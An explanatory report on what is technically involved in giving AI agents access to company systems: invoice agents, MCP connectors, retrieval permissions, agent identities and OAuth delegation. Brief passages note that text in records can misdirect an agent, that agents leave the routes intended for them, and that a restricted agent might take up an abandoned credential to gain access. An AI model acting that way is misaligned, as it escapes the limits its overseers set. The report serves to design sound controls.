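# Giving AI agents access to company information, transactions, decisions and communications: what is technically feasible

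## What it means to give an AI agent a working place in a company

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose its own steps toward a goal and carries them out through other software. A chatbot can write a letter to a supplier, but a person still has to send it. An agent can look up the supplier's address, send the letter and note in the accounts that it went out. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, contrasts copilots, which produce content on request, with autopilots, which act. In January 2025, OpenAI released its first agent, Operator, which ordered groceries and booked flights through a web browser. Software companies now also sell agents that work inside office programs, such as accounting, expense and email systems.

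An AI agent doing office work can need four kinds of access. It needs information, meaning the company's records and correspondence. It needs to carry out transactions, which include both changing records and moving money. It may need decision rights, meaning the authority to settle particular kinds of questions without asking anyone else. It also needs to send messages to staff and to people outside the company. A company can grant each kind of access fully, partly or not at all.

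### One supplier invoice

Supplier invoices are a good example because nearly every company receives them, and handling a single one can require all four kinds of access. Microsoft sells an agent for handling them, the Payables Agent, as part of its accounting and business-management software, Business Central. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview (preview)* describes the steps an invoice goes through.

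A supplier emails a PDF to a mailbox that the agent monitors. The agent imports the message, and an employee whom Microsoft calls the agent supervisor reviews it. A text-recognition service then extracts the supplier's details, amounts, dates and line items from the PDF. To identify the supplier, Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* says, the agent tries an exact match on tax registration numbers and compares names and addresses. If exact matching fails, it runs an AI search through the supplier list and past transactions. The agent also suggests a ledger account for each line. All this goes into a draft, which a person can correct. The finished draft becomes a purchase invoice, ready for someone to approve and post, which means recording it in the ledger as money the company owes.

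Even for this small job, the agent needs the mailbox, the supplier list, the chart of accounts and earlier invoices. Most of this information is in Business Central, which here is the system of record, the software whose entries the organization treats as official. An error there matters more than one in the agent's private notes about a supplier, because other people and programs will act on it.

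An agent usually relies on tools to change anything there. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as searching a file store, posting an invoice or sending an email, and many companies now connect tools to agents through an open standard called the Model Context Protocol. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, treat tool use as a form of delegation in which the user hands the agent a task, and the agent must understand and compare all its tools before choosing one to carry it out. Each added tool lets the agent do more, but they point out that a large toolset raises the chance of faulty tool calls.

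Handling an invoice also involves deciding whether a PDF is an invoice at all, which supplier sent it, whether the cost belongs under office supplies or equipment, and whether the company should pay. Microsoft's agent makes the first three decisions when it is confident and stops to ask when it is not, but it leaves the decision to pay to people.

In Microsoft's version, the agent communicates mostly within the company. It notifies its supervisor when it needs help, and Microsoft describes no step in which it writes to the supplier. Software from Ramp, a US company that sells corporate cards and bill-payment tools, drafts replies to suppliers' emails in a connected Gmail or Outlook inbox, under rules the customer writes.

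### Powers that come apart

A company can give an AI agent separate powers to read a record, propose a change to it, make the change and tell a supplier about it. Ramp, for example, lets customers choose whether its software reads mail from anyone, from employees and known suppliers, or from employees only. Separate switches control whether the software drafts replies to suppliers and whether it turns draft bills into actual bills. Even with the second switch on, it will not create a bill if the supplier has little history, if it often coded that supplier's past bills incorrectly, if a policy check fails, or if the bill looks like a duplicate or a fraud. Any bill it does create still goes to the customer's human approvers. Payment is another separate power. For eligible invoices, the software automatically creates a virtual card for the exact amount, enters the card details in the supplier's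 web portal on the due date and then matches the charge to the bill.

These powers differ in how much harm a mistake does and in whether anyone can undo it. A bad draft wastes a minute of a reviewer's time. A wrong accounting entry distorts the books until an accountant reverses it. A payment to the wrong account may never be recovered, and no one can unsend a message. Errors in reading are mostly harmless, but an agent with read access can leak a record, and a leak can't be reversed. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, points out that the same agent can carry vastly different risks depending on whether it can write to outsiders, modify records, export data or trigger payments.

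Even actions that seem clerical can be high-risk. Microsoft classes creating a supplier record as a high-risk action that needs human approval, presumably because the record determines where later payments go. When the Payables Agent creates a new supplier, it fills in the fields it can and leaves the record blocked, so no invoice from that supplier can proceed until a person lifts the block. Microsoft did not give the agent the ability to approve suppliers.

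Decision rights can also be granted separately from the other powers. Ramp reported that its agents had issued 90,000 approval recommendations and that customers accepted 90% of them. A person made the decision in those cases. Accounting Today's *Ramp releases AI agents for expense approvals, analytics* describes a related product in which agents can approve low-risk expenses on their own or pass a recommendation to the human approver. The agent may read the same receipt and reach the same conclusion in both cases, but when it approves the expense itself, no human approver can catch an error before approval.

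Accountants have long divided such powers among people. The US Government Accountability Office's *Federal Internal Control Standards*, written for federal agencies, says managers should consider having one person approve spending, another hold the money and a third keep the books. An agent with every kind of access would combine all three roles. One remedy is to divide the roles among several agents. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) splits accounts payable into eight functions and lists payment proposal and payment execution separately. Dividing duties among agents probably protects a company less than dividing them among people. The World Economic Forum warns that many of a company's agents may run on the same underlying model, so that a single weakness in the model affects all of them at once. GAO concedes that separating duties cannot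 fully protect against employees who collude, and two copies of one model can make the same mistake without colluding.

Two words need keeping apart here. A permission is what a system will technically let an identified user or agent do. Authority is what the organization has decided an agent may do on its behalf. In Business Central an administrator assigns the agent a profile and sets of permissions, and the agent, which has its own user identity, cannot go beyond them. But a company may want its agent to settle only invoices under $500 from suppliers it has known for a year, while the permission it actually hands over is "edit purchase documents". The agent then has more permission than authority, and only its instructions cover the difference. (The World Economic Forum uses "authority" for the permissions themselves, which hides this gap.)

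A goal also doesn't settle how much authority the agent has. Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction leaves open whether the agent may use any platform, when it must come back and ask, and whether it may hand part of the work to other agents. An employee would fill these gaps guided by custom and fear of dismissal.

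### What automation did before agents

Very little of the access described so far is new in itself. For decades, companies' computers have exchanged orders, invoices and shipping notices in fixed formats, a practice called electronic data interchange (EDI). The American National Standards Institute chartered a committee in 1979 to write common formats for the United States, and a United Nations body took up an international version in 1986. Most EU companies that sold electronically in 2022 sold through websites, but Eurostat's *E-commerce statistics* show that EDI-type orders brought in more turnover than website sales. Trading firms have also long let programs place orders on exchanges without a person approving each one.

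Ford had automated much of its invoice processing by 1990. According to *Reengineering Work* (Hammer, 1990), the company's North American accounts payable department employed more than 500 people, who compared 14 items of data across purchase orders, delivery records and invoices and spent most of their time on mismatches. Ford then told its suppliers to stop sending invoices. Buyers entered each order in a database. When goods arrived, a clerk at the dock checked that an order existed and recorded the delivery, or sent the goods back. The computer matched three items (part number, unit of measure and supplier code) and prepared the cheque, which the department posted to the supplier. Hammer, a consultant who was promoting this kind of redesign, reports that staff fell by 75% wherever Ford introduced the new process.

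That computer read company records, changed them and set payments in motion. In a sense it also decided to pay, but people had already made that decision for every case when they wrote the matching rule. The arrangement also depended on refusing deliveries that had no matching order. EDI is similarly restrictive, since both trading partners have to adopt the same format. Companies now buy agents to handle documents that fit neither scheme, such as a PDF from a plumber who doesn't use EDI.

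Later products narrowed the gap but did not close it. Platforms for robotic process automation and workflow automation let office staff assemble a process from ready-made blocks. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) notes that many of these platforms have since added blocks that call an AI agent, for instance to draft a reply to a customer or route a message to the right colleague. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026), a study of processes built on the automation platform n8n, examines one that tracks invoice payments. The workflow first runs text recognition, then uses Anthropic's model Claude to extract the invoice details, and then compares them with records in a database. Someone set the order of these steps in advance, so the model performs its one step and does not choose the next.

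The World Economic Forum makes the same distinction. It classes a process as automation, however complicated, if people fixed the steps beforehand, and says an agent is likely to suit a job when people can state the goal and constraints but not the steps.

The Payables Agent counts as an agent under that distinction. It works in Business Central much as an employee would, starting from a home screen, opening pages, choosing actions and typing into fields. The AI chooses each step based on what is on the page and on general instructions in ordinary language. Microsoft states that the steps "aren't hardcoded". If the program rejects an entry, the agent can read the error message and try something else. It can also find and fill in fields that a customer added and Microsoft never saw.

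Companies pay for this flexibility, but it makes the agent harder to control. An auditor could read Ford's matching rule and know what the computer would do with any delivery, but nobody can predict every path the Payables Agent might take through the software. The company therefore has to limit the agent from outside, by restricting its permissions, blocking records and requiring approvals that the agent cannot give itself.

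### Four meanings of "feasible"

Giving an agent one of these powers can be feasible in four senses: someone can connect the agent to the system, the agent then does the work reliably, the company can limit what it does, and the law and the organization permit it. For the same agent and the same task, it is often feasible in some of these senses but not others.

Microsoft's Payables Agent already has the connection it needs to post invoices, because it operates the screens of Business Central, which has a posting function. Microsoft nonetheless limits the agent to drafts and says it will never post an invoice without explicit human approval. Ramp allows more automation, including automatic card payments. When connection is the obstacle, the reasons are usually mundane. In the version Microsoft documented in mid-2026, the agent accepts only PDFs of at most 10 pages and up to 100 emails a day,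 so it can't process an invoice that a supplier sends as a spreadsheet.

Ramp's coding of bills passes the test of connection but only partly passes that of reliability. By the company's own count, the agent it introduced in October 2025 filled in accounting fields correctly the first time in 85% of cases. Newer models may well do better. Whether 85% is good enough depends on what the agent is allowed to do. That rate saves work if a bookkeeper checks every draft, but would put too many errors in the ledger if entries were posted without review. The 90% acceptance rate for Ramp's approval recommendations is harder to interpret because it measures how often people agreed with the agent, including any who clicked "approve" out of habit, rather than how often the agent was right.

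Bounding an agent limits the damage it can do but does not make it more accurate. Microsoft can hold the Payables Agent to its assigned permissions and still warn customers that its supplier matches may be wrong. A reliable but unbounded agent is more worrying. If an agent has never misposted an invoice but logs in with the finance director's full access, the company can rely only on the agent's track record.

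Law and company rules, the fourth sense of permission, can rule out work that an agent might do well. Before a company pays a new supplier, someone usually phones the supplier's finance department to confirm the bank details, and Microsoft notes that in many places a successful audit requires this call. That requirement would still apply even if an agent could hold a convincing phone conversation.

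Some of the present limits, though, are product decisions that their makers expect to revise. In Microsoft's process diagram for the preview of its Payables Agent, dashed lines mark steps that the company plans to make optional eventually, depending on how the customer configures the agent. According to the FAQ, a person must still approve actions such as creating suppliers and converting drafts into purchase invoices.

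## How agents connect to company software and read its records

An AI model produces text and cannot open a ledger or a mailbox by itself, so other software has to send its requests to the company's systems and return the results. The model usually makes these requests as tool calls, and the most common format for them is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024.

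### One tool call

Suppose an employee asks an agent whether the company has already paid a plumber for a repair in March. The accounting system has a connector, which is software that exposes a company system to agents as a set of tools. The Model Context Protocol (2026) documentation, which calls a connector a "server", describes the exchange that follows.

The application that runs the agent first requests a list of tools from the connector. For each tool, the connector returns a name, a plain-language description and a schema that specifies the tool's inputs. For example, a tool named "find_invoices" might require a supplier's name and optionally accept a date range. The application combines the lists from all its connectors and sends them to the model with the employee's question.

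The model then writes a request instead of an answer, naming find_invoices and filling in the plumber's name and the dates. The application intercepts the request and sends it to the right connector, which runs the search in the accounting system and returns the result, usually as text. The application adds the result to the model's context, which is everything the model can take into account when it writes its next output. The model can now answer the employee or call another tool, for instance to look up the matching payment.

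The model reaches the accounting system only through tools, which it chooses by their descriptions. A vague description can lead it to choose the wrong tool, and it can do only what the connector's author provided for. The tool's result enters the same context as the employee's instructions, so text inside a record could misdirect the agent.

An application can ask a person to approve a model's tool call before running it. The Model Context Protocol specification of July 2026 recommends that someone should always be able to refuse a call, but it leaves the design to the application's developers. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) classified 1,723 applications on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. About 91% kept some log of tool calls and 77% had switches for turning connectors or tools on and off, but only 37% stopped for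 approval before a tool ran. A log helps an accountant trace a wrong entry but doesn't prevent it. Commercial office products may be stricter than this sample of public projects.

### Three routes into a system

Besides using a connector, an agent has two other common ways to connect to company software. It can write and run its own code against the system's programming interface (API), the set of commands the system accepts from other programs. It can also operate the screen as a person would. Software sends the model a screenshot or a structured description of the page, and the model returns clicks and keystrokes. Microsoft's Payables Agent works this way.

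*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) compared the routes on 729 tasks in three business systems: ServiceNow for IT support, GitLab for software development and ERPNext for accounting and stock. The researchers work for ServiceNow. They used connectors that other programmers had published, without improving them. The ranges below cover the four models they tested, and newer models have since overtaken all four.

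| Route | Tasks completed | Cost per task | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published MCP connector | 33–39% | $0.11–$0.58 | No tool for a necessary step |
| Screen, through a browser | 69–80% | $0.43–$3.97 | Long click sequences, awkward page layouts |
| Programming interface | 73–79% | $0.09–$1.22 | Functions that the interface lacks or that depend on a browser session |

One task was to order an iPad Pro from a company catalog. The agent with the connector found the iPad but had no tool to order it, so it opened a support ticket. The agent that used the screen reached the catalog page but failed to navigate a frame embedded in it. The agent that used the programming interface sent badly formed requests, some to the wrong addresses, then read the error messages and placed the order at about a tenth of the screen agent's cost.

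The connectors did badly mainly because they lacked functions the tasks needed. The ServiceNow connector had 83 narrow tools, and agents using it completed fewer than a fifth of the tasks. The ERPNext connector had only seven tools, but they could handle any type of record, and agents using it completed more than half. When the team gave an agent a single tool that could send any request to the programming interface, nearly the whole gap closed, so MCP itself was not the obstacle.

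Such a broad tool gives a company less control over its agent. A connector with ten narrow tools restricts the agent to ten kinds of action, whereas a tool that passes on any request leaves the agent limited only by its account's permissions. Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), mostly from Microsoft, found the same trade-off with newer models in *Is Bash All You Need?* They tested agents in a simulated software company with either a catalog of 60 tools or a command line that could run any code. Scores rose from about 45% with the catalog to between 67% and 69% with the command line, and the cost per task for Claude Opus 4.8 fell from $1.20 to $0.37. On tasks from banking, consulting and law, the gain was only 5 to 7 points. The team recommends the command line where a company can isolate the environment in which the code runs, and a fixed catalog where security or compliance rules require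 one. A finance department will usually need the fixed catalog, so its agent will be able to do less.

An agent may not keep to the route that a company intended. In one experiment in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), agents used only the attached MCP tools in just six of 21 runs. In *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026), agents had both a screen and a connector. About three quarters of the tasks had a usable tool, but even the model built for reasoning called one on fewer than one in five tasks. A company that installs a connector to restrict an agent also has to close the other routes.

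Of the three routes, screen operation has probably improved the most. In June 2026 Zhou, Zhang and colleagues gave screen agents and command-line agents the same 440 desktop tasks. The best screen agent completed 59% and the best command-line agent 48%, or 69% after the researchers extended the set of commands. By November, *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026) reported a difference of four points or less when the same model did the same operations by either route, and the screen did better in two of four comparisons. Claude Fable 5 scored 86% in August on OSWorld-Verified, a standard test of operating a computer by its screen, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). Such tests somewhat overstate agents' abilities. In *OSWorld2.0*, Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a set of 108 long workflows because existing tests missed the length and complexity of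 real computer work. Cost also remains a disadvantage, because screenshots make up most of what a screen agent processes.

### Finding records across many stores

Answering a question such as "What did we promise this customer about late deliveries?" may require a contract from a file store, an email thread, notes in the sales system and a chat message. An agent can search each store with a separate tool, read the results and search again with better terms. Alternatively, the company can build a single index over all the stores. Indexing software copies the documents, splits them into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. A search converts the question in the same way and returns the passages with the closest numbers, even if they share no words with the question.

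An advantage of searching each store separately is that, if the agent signs in as the employee, each store applies its existing access rules. A shared index holds copies of documents, which lose their access rules unless the indexing software copies those too. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposed design for governing AI inside companies, therefore requires the search to check both whether a document is relevant and whether this user or agent may retrieve it for this purpose. It also calls for a record of each decision to allow, deny or redact, with the reason. The check has to happen before the model reads the passage because, as *CAGE-1* (2026) points out, it is too late to apply a policy once the agent has generated its response. Copied rules can also become outdated, so an employee who has left a project may keep finding its files until the index next updates.

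Someone also has to decide whether the agent's access rights, the user's, or both should limit what the agent returns. An agent that serves a whole department from its own account may be able to open a file that the person asking is not allowed to see. *CAGE-1* warns against treating the two kinds of access as interchangeable. The cautious rule is to return only what both the user and the agent are allowed to see.

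Even a perfect filter enforces any mistakes in the company's access rules. Suppose a manager accidentally shared a salary spreadsheet with the entire staff in 2019, but almost nobody saw it because nobody knew which folder it was in. An agent that searches by meaning will find it as soon as an employee asks what engineers earn, and the filter will let it through because the sharing settings give everyone access. A company can correct its sharing settings before it switches the search on, or restrict the agent to a few data stores that someone has checked.

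Asking the employee to approve each access is less promising. Phones use such prompts for location or camera access, but *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) notes that an agent may need many separate pieces of data for one query. People who get many approval requests soon stop reading them.

In a large company, the agent must also find the right tool before it can find the record. According to the Model Context Protocol roadmap of August 2026, an agent with a large toolset may choose the wrong tool, and a hundred tools use up context before anyone has asked a question. The project is working on connectors that show a few tools first and more as the task becomes clearer. Some evidence suggests this would help. In *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026) sorted candidate tools by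 function instead of presenting one flat list. All four models they tested completed more tasks, by up to 12 percentage points when the list was crowded.

### The July 2026 release

Early versions of MCP suited a programmer with one agent on one laptop better than a company with thousands of employees. An agent and a connector opened a session with an initial exchange of messages, and the connector then had to keep a record of that session. A busy company runs many copies of the same connector and spreads the traffic among them, so it had to route each agent back to the copy that held its session or give all the copies access to a shared store of sessions. In *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*, McCaffrey (2026), a Microsoft engineer and one of the protocol's core maintainers, describes this as the main obstacle to large deployments.

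The 28 July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol removed sessions. Each request now carries the protocol version, the capabilities of the application that sends it and normally that application's identity, so any copy of the connector can answer. Some jobs, such as completing a half-finished purchase order, still need information kept from one call to the next. For these, the protocol's release post recommends that the connector issue an explicit reference, which the model passes back with its next call.

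Other changes make agents easier to restrict. The outer part of a message now includes the tool's name, which a company's network equipment can read. The company could therefore block every call to a tool that posts invoices without inspecting the rest of the traffic. A connector can also pause a call to ask the user for a missing detail or a confirmation. Supabase, a database company, plans to use this before running a query that would delete data. For work that takes longer than one exchange, an extension lets the connector give the agent a reference for checking progress later.

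The release also aligned MCP's sign-in rules with the standards that corporate identity systems such as Microsoft Entra and Okta already follow. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) explains that an administrator can now approve a connector once for a whole organization, and employees then get access based on their existing groups.

Many company systems sit on private networks that outside services cannot reach. Tunnels let AI agents reach these systems, but they are products of the AI companies and not part of the protocol. InfoQ (2026) reported that Anthropic introduced its tunnels in May, two months before the release. The customer runs two small programs inside its network. One opens an outgoing connection to Anthropic's side and keeps it open, so the company does not have to open its firewall to incoming traffic. When an employee uses the connector, Claude's request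 arrives over that connection, and the second program forwards it to the right internal system. Cloudflare, which carries the connection, can see when data moves and how much, but cannot read it.

OpenAI's *Secure MCP Tunnel* works on the same principle, with a program inside the network that repeatedly checks OpenAI for waiting requests. By default, it allows 600 requests a minute and drops any that take more than 120 seconds, so a year-end report that took longer would fail unless the connector returned it in stages. With either product, someone must already have built a connector for the internal system. Anthropic also warns that its tunnel does not sign in to the connector, so the connector must verify who sent each request.

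### What the growth figures count

According to the release post, MCP's main software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month. On the same day, Anthropic put the figure at more than 400 million, four times as many as at the start of the year, and listed over 950 connectors in Claude's directory. Download counts show how often programmers' machines fetch the code, and perhaps how many programmers are building with MCP, but they do not measure use. An automated test system may download the same kit hundreds of times a day, while a connector that serves 10,000 employees from one central server may need only one download.

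Figures for actual use are scarcer. Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, reported that agents made nearly 20% of the interactive queries on its product each month. Its customers are mostly software engineers, so the share in a payroll or purchasing system could be very different.

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, is the most detailed study of what agents' tools are for. Stein collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public connectors created between November 2024 and February 2026, and estimated their use from downloads. An AI model sorted the tools into those that read data, those that analyze it, and action tools, which change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Human checkers agreed with the model's sorting 81% of the time.

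By that measure, action tools rose from 27% of use to 65% in 16 months. Most of the rise came from general tools for controlling a browser or a computer, so it isn't evidence that agents are taking over the posting of invoices. The measure is also rough, because Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the connectors and counted each download as one use of every tool in the connector, including tools that nobody ever called. Tools that only read data were still the largest group by number published, at about half.

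Software work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of connector downloads. Tools for finance, business management and customer service made up 18% of the total, but their connectors drew only 5% of downloads. Tang and colleagues later mapped a far larger collection of 1.33 million tools and concluded that 85% served fields other than software development. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because Stein left out connectors that no GitHub user had starred, and Stein's software category includes IT systems of every kind, including search and security tools. Tang and colleagues also counted published tools, whether or not anyone had installed them.

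AI systems also increasingly help write the connectors. Stein found traces of AI assistance in 6% of new connectors in January 2025 and in 62% by February 2026. The traces were labels that coding agents leave, such as a co-author credit, so the percentages exclude unlabeled help and do not show how much of the code the AI wrote. Still, a company that once needed a programmer for several weeks to connect an in-house system can probably now do it much faster.

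Public repositories cannot show how many companies have done so, because a connector to a firm's own payroll system is private code on a private server that nobody outside the firm downloads. Stein's figures also exclude connectors that run remotely and those built into chatbots, which office workers are most likely to use. Stein cautions that the data may mostly reflect what developers are trying out, and it is best read that way. It gives a lower limit on what agents can reach but is little evidence of which company records they read every day.

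### Faults in the connectors

Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, examined 279 public projects that contain a connector and found 3,282 bug reports. Of these, 407, about one in eight, concerned MCP itself. Most connector bugs are therefore of the kind found in any software, and ordinary testing should catch many of them. The team sorted the 407 MCP bugs into five categories, and the practitioners it surveyed confirmed that all five occur. Their recommendations include validating what a connector returns, checking configurations and keeping log messages separate from the protocol's own traffic. A failure rate can't be calculated from these counts because nobody knows how many calls succeeded.

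Some software faults are worse with an agent than with a person. If a search tool returns only the first 50 invoices and gives no sign that there are more, the model may conclude that a bill is not a duplicate and draft a payment. An employee who knows the supplier sends 200 invoices a year might notice that some are missing. The MCP roadmap describes a related weakness in the protocol. A connector can return the same result in more than one form, and its developer cannot tell which form the model will receive.

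Upkeep also varies widely. Tang and colleagues counted 18 public tools that send an email through Gmail. When they collected the tools, one had been updated 15 days earlier, while another had gone 480 days without an update. For 60% of the functions they examined, some of the competing projects had active maintainers and others did not. A company that picks a connector by its name could easily end up with an abandoned one.

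### What a connection does not solve

Many older systems have no programming interface, so connectors cannot reach them. An agent that operates the screen often can, provided the program still runs on a machine the agent can control. However, it can read only what the screen displays, and a change in the layout can cause it to make mistakes. Modern programming interfaces also have gaps. Bechard and colleagues describe a drag-and-drop editor for building automated workflows in ServiceNow that has no counterpart in the public programming interface. An administrator can also act temporarily as another user with two clicks, but none of the agents that worked through the programming interface managed to do this. The system reported success, but nothing changed. The researchers urge software makers to let programs do whatever a user can do on the screen, though this will not help companies whose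 suppliers no longer develop the product.

The more records an agent can read, the more of them will disagree. A file store may hold a contract's draft, signed version and later amendment, while the sales system shows a price that matches none of them. A search by meaning will rate all of these as highly relevant. *CAGE-1* lists outdated, duplicated and contradictory material among the risks of retrieval, and describes acting on a stale record as more dangerous than answering from one. An agent that finds two conflicting prices can ask a person, but an agent that finds only the old price has no sign of a problem. Companies deal with this by naming one system of record for each kind of fact, which they have to do before the agent starts work.

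Some of what agents need to know is not in any record. Bechard and colleagues let agents keep notes between tasks, and the agents wrote mostly about pitfalls they had discovered by trial and error. For example, an ERPNext setting whose name suggests that an invoice requires a sales order allowed invoices without one. The notes raised the agents' success on ERPNext by about 5 percentage points and cut the cost of ServiceNow tasks by 44%. These agents were learning in test systems, where failed attempts harmed no one, but the same trial and error in a live ledger might post a real invoice.

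Trial and error works on software because software reacts the same way each time, but it works much less well on understandings between people. If the founder once promised a customer an extra 30 days to pay and told only the bookkeeper, an agent with access to every system in the company will find a series of late payments that nobody chased. It can't tell whether the founder allowed them or the company overlooked them until someone asks the bookkeeper.

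## How an agent proves who it is and what it may do

When an agent tries to change a supplier's bank details in the accounting system, the system has to check who is making the request (authentication) and whether that user or program may make the change (authorization). The agent therefore needs a credential, which is a secret or signed token that proves who is acting. A company can let the agent use an employee's login, let it share an account with other programs, or give it its own identity. The choice determines what an auditor can find out afterwards and how easily anyone can stop the agent.

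### Borrowed, shared and separate identities

The quickest way to give an agent access is to lend it an employee's login. Suppose Maria, a clerk in accounts payable, gives the agent her password or runs it on her laptop under her own account. The agent can then do anything Maria can do. If it changes a supplier's bank details, the audit trail (the system's record of who did what) shows that Maria changed them, and neither she nor the company can prove which of the two did it. To cut the agent off, an administrator has to reset Maria's password and end her open sessions, which interrupts her work too. If she leaves the company, the agent stops when the IT department closes her account, possibly halfway through the month-end accounts.

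*Back to the Future*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) posted in August 2026, describes this kind of login lending as common. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used sign-in standards, likewise reports that services often cannot tell agents from users. Agents that operate a browser make this worse because they bypass the authorization checks built into programming interfaces. However, an agent can operate screens without a borrowed login. Microsoft's Payables Agent, for example, does so under its own user identity.

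A shared service account belongs to software instead of a person. A company might already have one for the nightly transfer of sales figures into the ledger, and a programmer could give the agent the same key. The audit trail would then show that "finance-service" changed the bank details. Maria would no longer be blamed, but the change could have come from the agent, the nightly transfer or anyone who had found the key, and there would be no record of who gave the agent the job. To withdraw the agent's access, an administrator has to replace the key. The administrator may put this off because the nightly transfer will fail until someone gives it the new key.

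These keys often last for months or years. NIST points out that a fixed key gives broad access to whoever presents it without proving who they are, and that people leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. An agent may be able to read those files. NIST warns that even a tightly restricted agent could find an abandoned credential while looking for a way to finish its task, and use it to get more access than the company intended.

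An agent with its own identity appears in the audit trail under its own name, ideally with the name of the person it was working for. An administrator can disable it without touching Maria's account or the nightly transfer. NIST recommends giving the agent its own identity and linking its credentials and permissions to the user or system that operates it. The company should also name an owner, an employee responsible for the agent, because otherwise nobody has a reason to switch it off when its project ends. When the owner leaves, the company has to find a new one or close the agent's accounts.

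Separate identities don't solve the problem of an agent in a team's chat channel that takes requests from people with different permissions. South found no popular protocol that supports agents shared in this way, because the main sign-in standards assume one user at a time. Everyone in the channel can read the agent's answers, so it would have to limit itself to what every member may see, not just the person who asked. In a large channel, that might be very little.

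### How a delegated token works

An agent's identity shows which agent is acting, but not on whose behalf. That requires delegation, in which a person gives the agent limited authority. Delegation usually relies on OAuth, a standard that gives one program limited access to another without revealing the user's password. For example, a scheduling app can use OAuth to read someone's calendar.

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, specify how a program trades one token for another. Suppose Maria asks a coordinating agent to prepare this month's invoices. The exchange could go as follows:

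1. Maria signs in, and the company's authorization server, the system that issues tokens, produces one that identifies her.
2. The agent sends the server Maria's token and a token that identifies the agent. It also names the system it wants to use and the permissions it wants there, which together form the token's scope.
3. The server checks both tokens and decides whether company policy lets this agent act for Maria. Her token can itself name an agent that may do so. The server can refuse the request or grant less than the agent asked for.
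4. The server issues a new token, typically signed so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. It names the issuer, Maria, the agent, the accounting system, the permissions and the time of expiry.
5. The agent attaches the token to its request. The accounting system checks that the token comes from a server it trusts, is meant for this system, has not expired and covers the action.

If the agent leaves its own token out of step 2, the server can issue only what Jones and colleagues call an impersonation token, which identifies Maria but not the agent. This is safer than giving the agent her password because the token's scope and lifetime can be limited, but the audit trail still attributes the agent's actions to Maria, as it would with a borrowed login.

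One token in the standard's examples lasts 60 seconds and another lasts an hour. Short lifetimes matter because most such tokens work for anyone who presents them. A newer addition to OAuth, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, makes the sender prove that it also holds a secret key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. An agent that takes a day to reconcile a quarter's accounts will outlast its first token and need some way to renew it, and whatever lets it renew is itself a long-lived credential that someone could steal.

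### When one agent calls another

Suppose the coordinating agent passes part of the work to a helper agent. The company allows the coordinator to read finance records and draft invoices. It allows the helper to read finance records and send email. Maria may do all of these things. While the helper works for the coordinator, the safe rule is to allow it only what both agents may do, which is the intersection of their permissions:

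{read finance records, draft invoices} ∩ {read finance records, send email} = {read finance records}

The helper loses email because otherwise the coordinator, which the company never allowed to send email, could ask the helper to send finance records out of the company. The helper doesn't gain the power to draft invoices, because the company never gave it that power, and a call from a more trusted agent shouldn't change this. If the helper calls a third agent, the set of permissions can shrink or stay the same but can't grow. The calculation should also include Maria's own permissions, as it does when an agent searches records for her.

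In a system that follows this rule, the coordinator sends a token with its request, and the helper exchanges that token for a new one at the authorization server. The lifetimes below are only examples.

| | Token the coordinator sends to the helper | Token the helper receives in exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Company's authorization server | Company's authorization server |
| Valid at | Helper agent | Accounting system |
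| On behalf of | Maria | Maria |
| Current actor | Coordinator | Helper |
| Earlier actors | None | Coordinator |
| Permissions | Read finance records, draft invoices | Read finance records |
| Lifetime | 10 minutes | 1 minute |

The rule also blocks some legitimate work. If an invoice lacks an order number, the coordinator can't have the helper email the supplier to ask for it. Someone must either allow the coordinator to send email or give the helper that job directly. Giving both agents every permission is a tempting shortcut, but the intersection of their permissions would then exclude nothing.

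Permissions such as "draft invoices" are also crude, since they put no limit on the amount. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests allows more detailed terms. In principle a token could then carry a limit such as "only invoices under $500 from suppliers known for a year", so that the agent's permission would match its authority. The accounting system would have to understand and enforce those terms, and many such systems probably don't. (Purchases can involve a separate signed record, the payment mandate, of what a person authorized an agent to buy.)

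### Where the chain breaks

The token exchange standard does not require an authorization server to calculate the intersection. Jones and colleagues provide for narrower tokens but leave the policy to each organization. A carelessly configured server might therefore give the helper a token for the email system as well, and the email system could not correct the mistake. Under the standard, a system that receives a token must base its decision on the token's main contents and the current actor, while earlier actors are "informational only". The email system would send the message because the token was valid, the agent was known and the action was permitted. The token would still contain the coordinator's name, but only an auditor could use it.

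This restriction is presumably sensible, since an email system would otherwise need to know the permissions of every agent further up the chain. But it means the whole rule depends on the server that issues the tokens.

In many chains, information about who is behind a request is lost before that point. If the helper uses its own fixed key, its request carries no information about Maria or the coordinator. A connector can have the same effect. South notes that after an agent signs in to a connector, the connector has to sign in separately to the system behind it, such as Salesforce, and that MCP had not fully standardized this step by October 2025. Developers often wrote their own solutions. If a developer chose a single service account, every request would reach Salesforce under the connector's identity, whoever had made it. Even with the sign-in rules in MCP's July 2026 release, a company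 has to check how each connector signs in to the system behind it.

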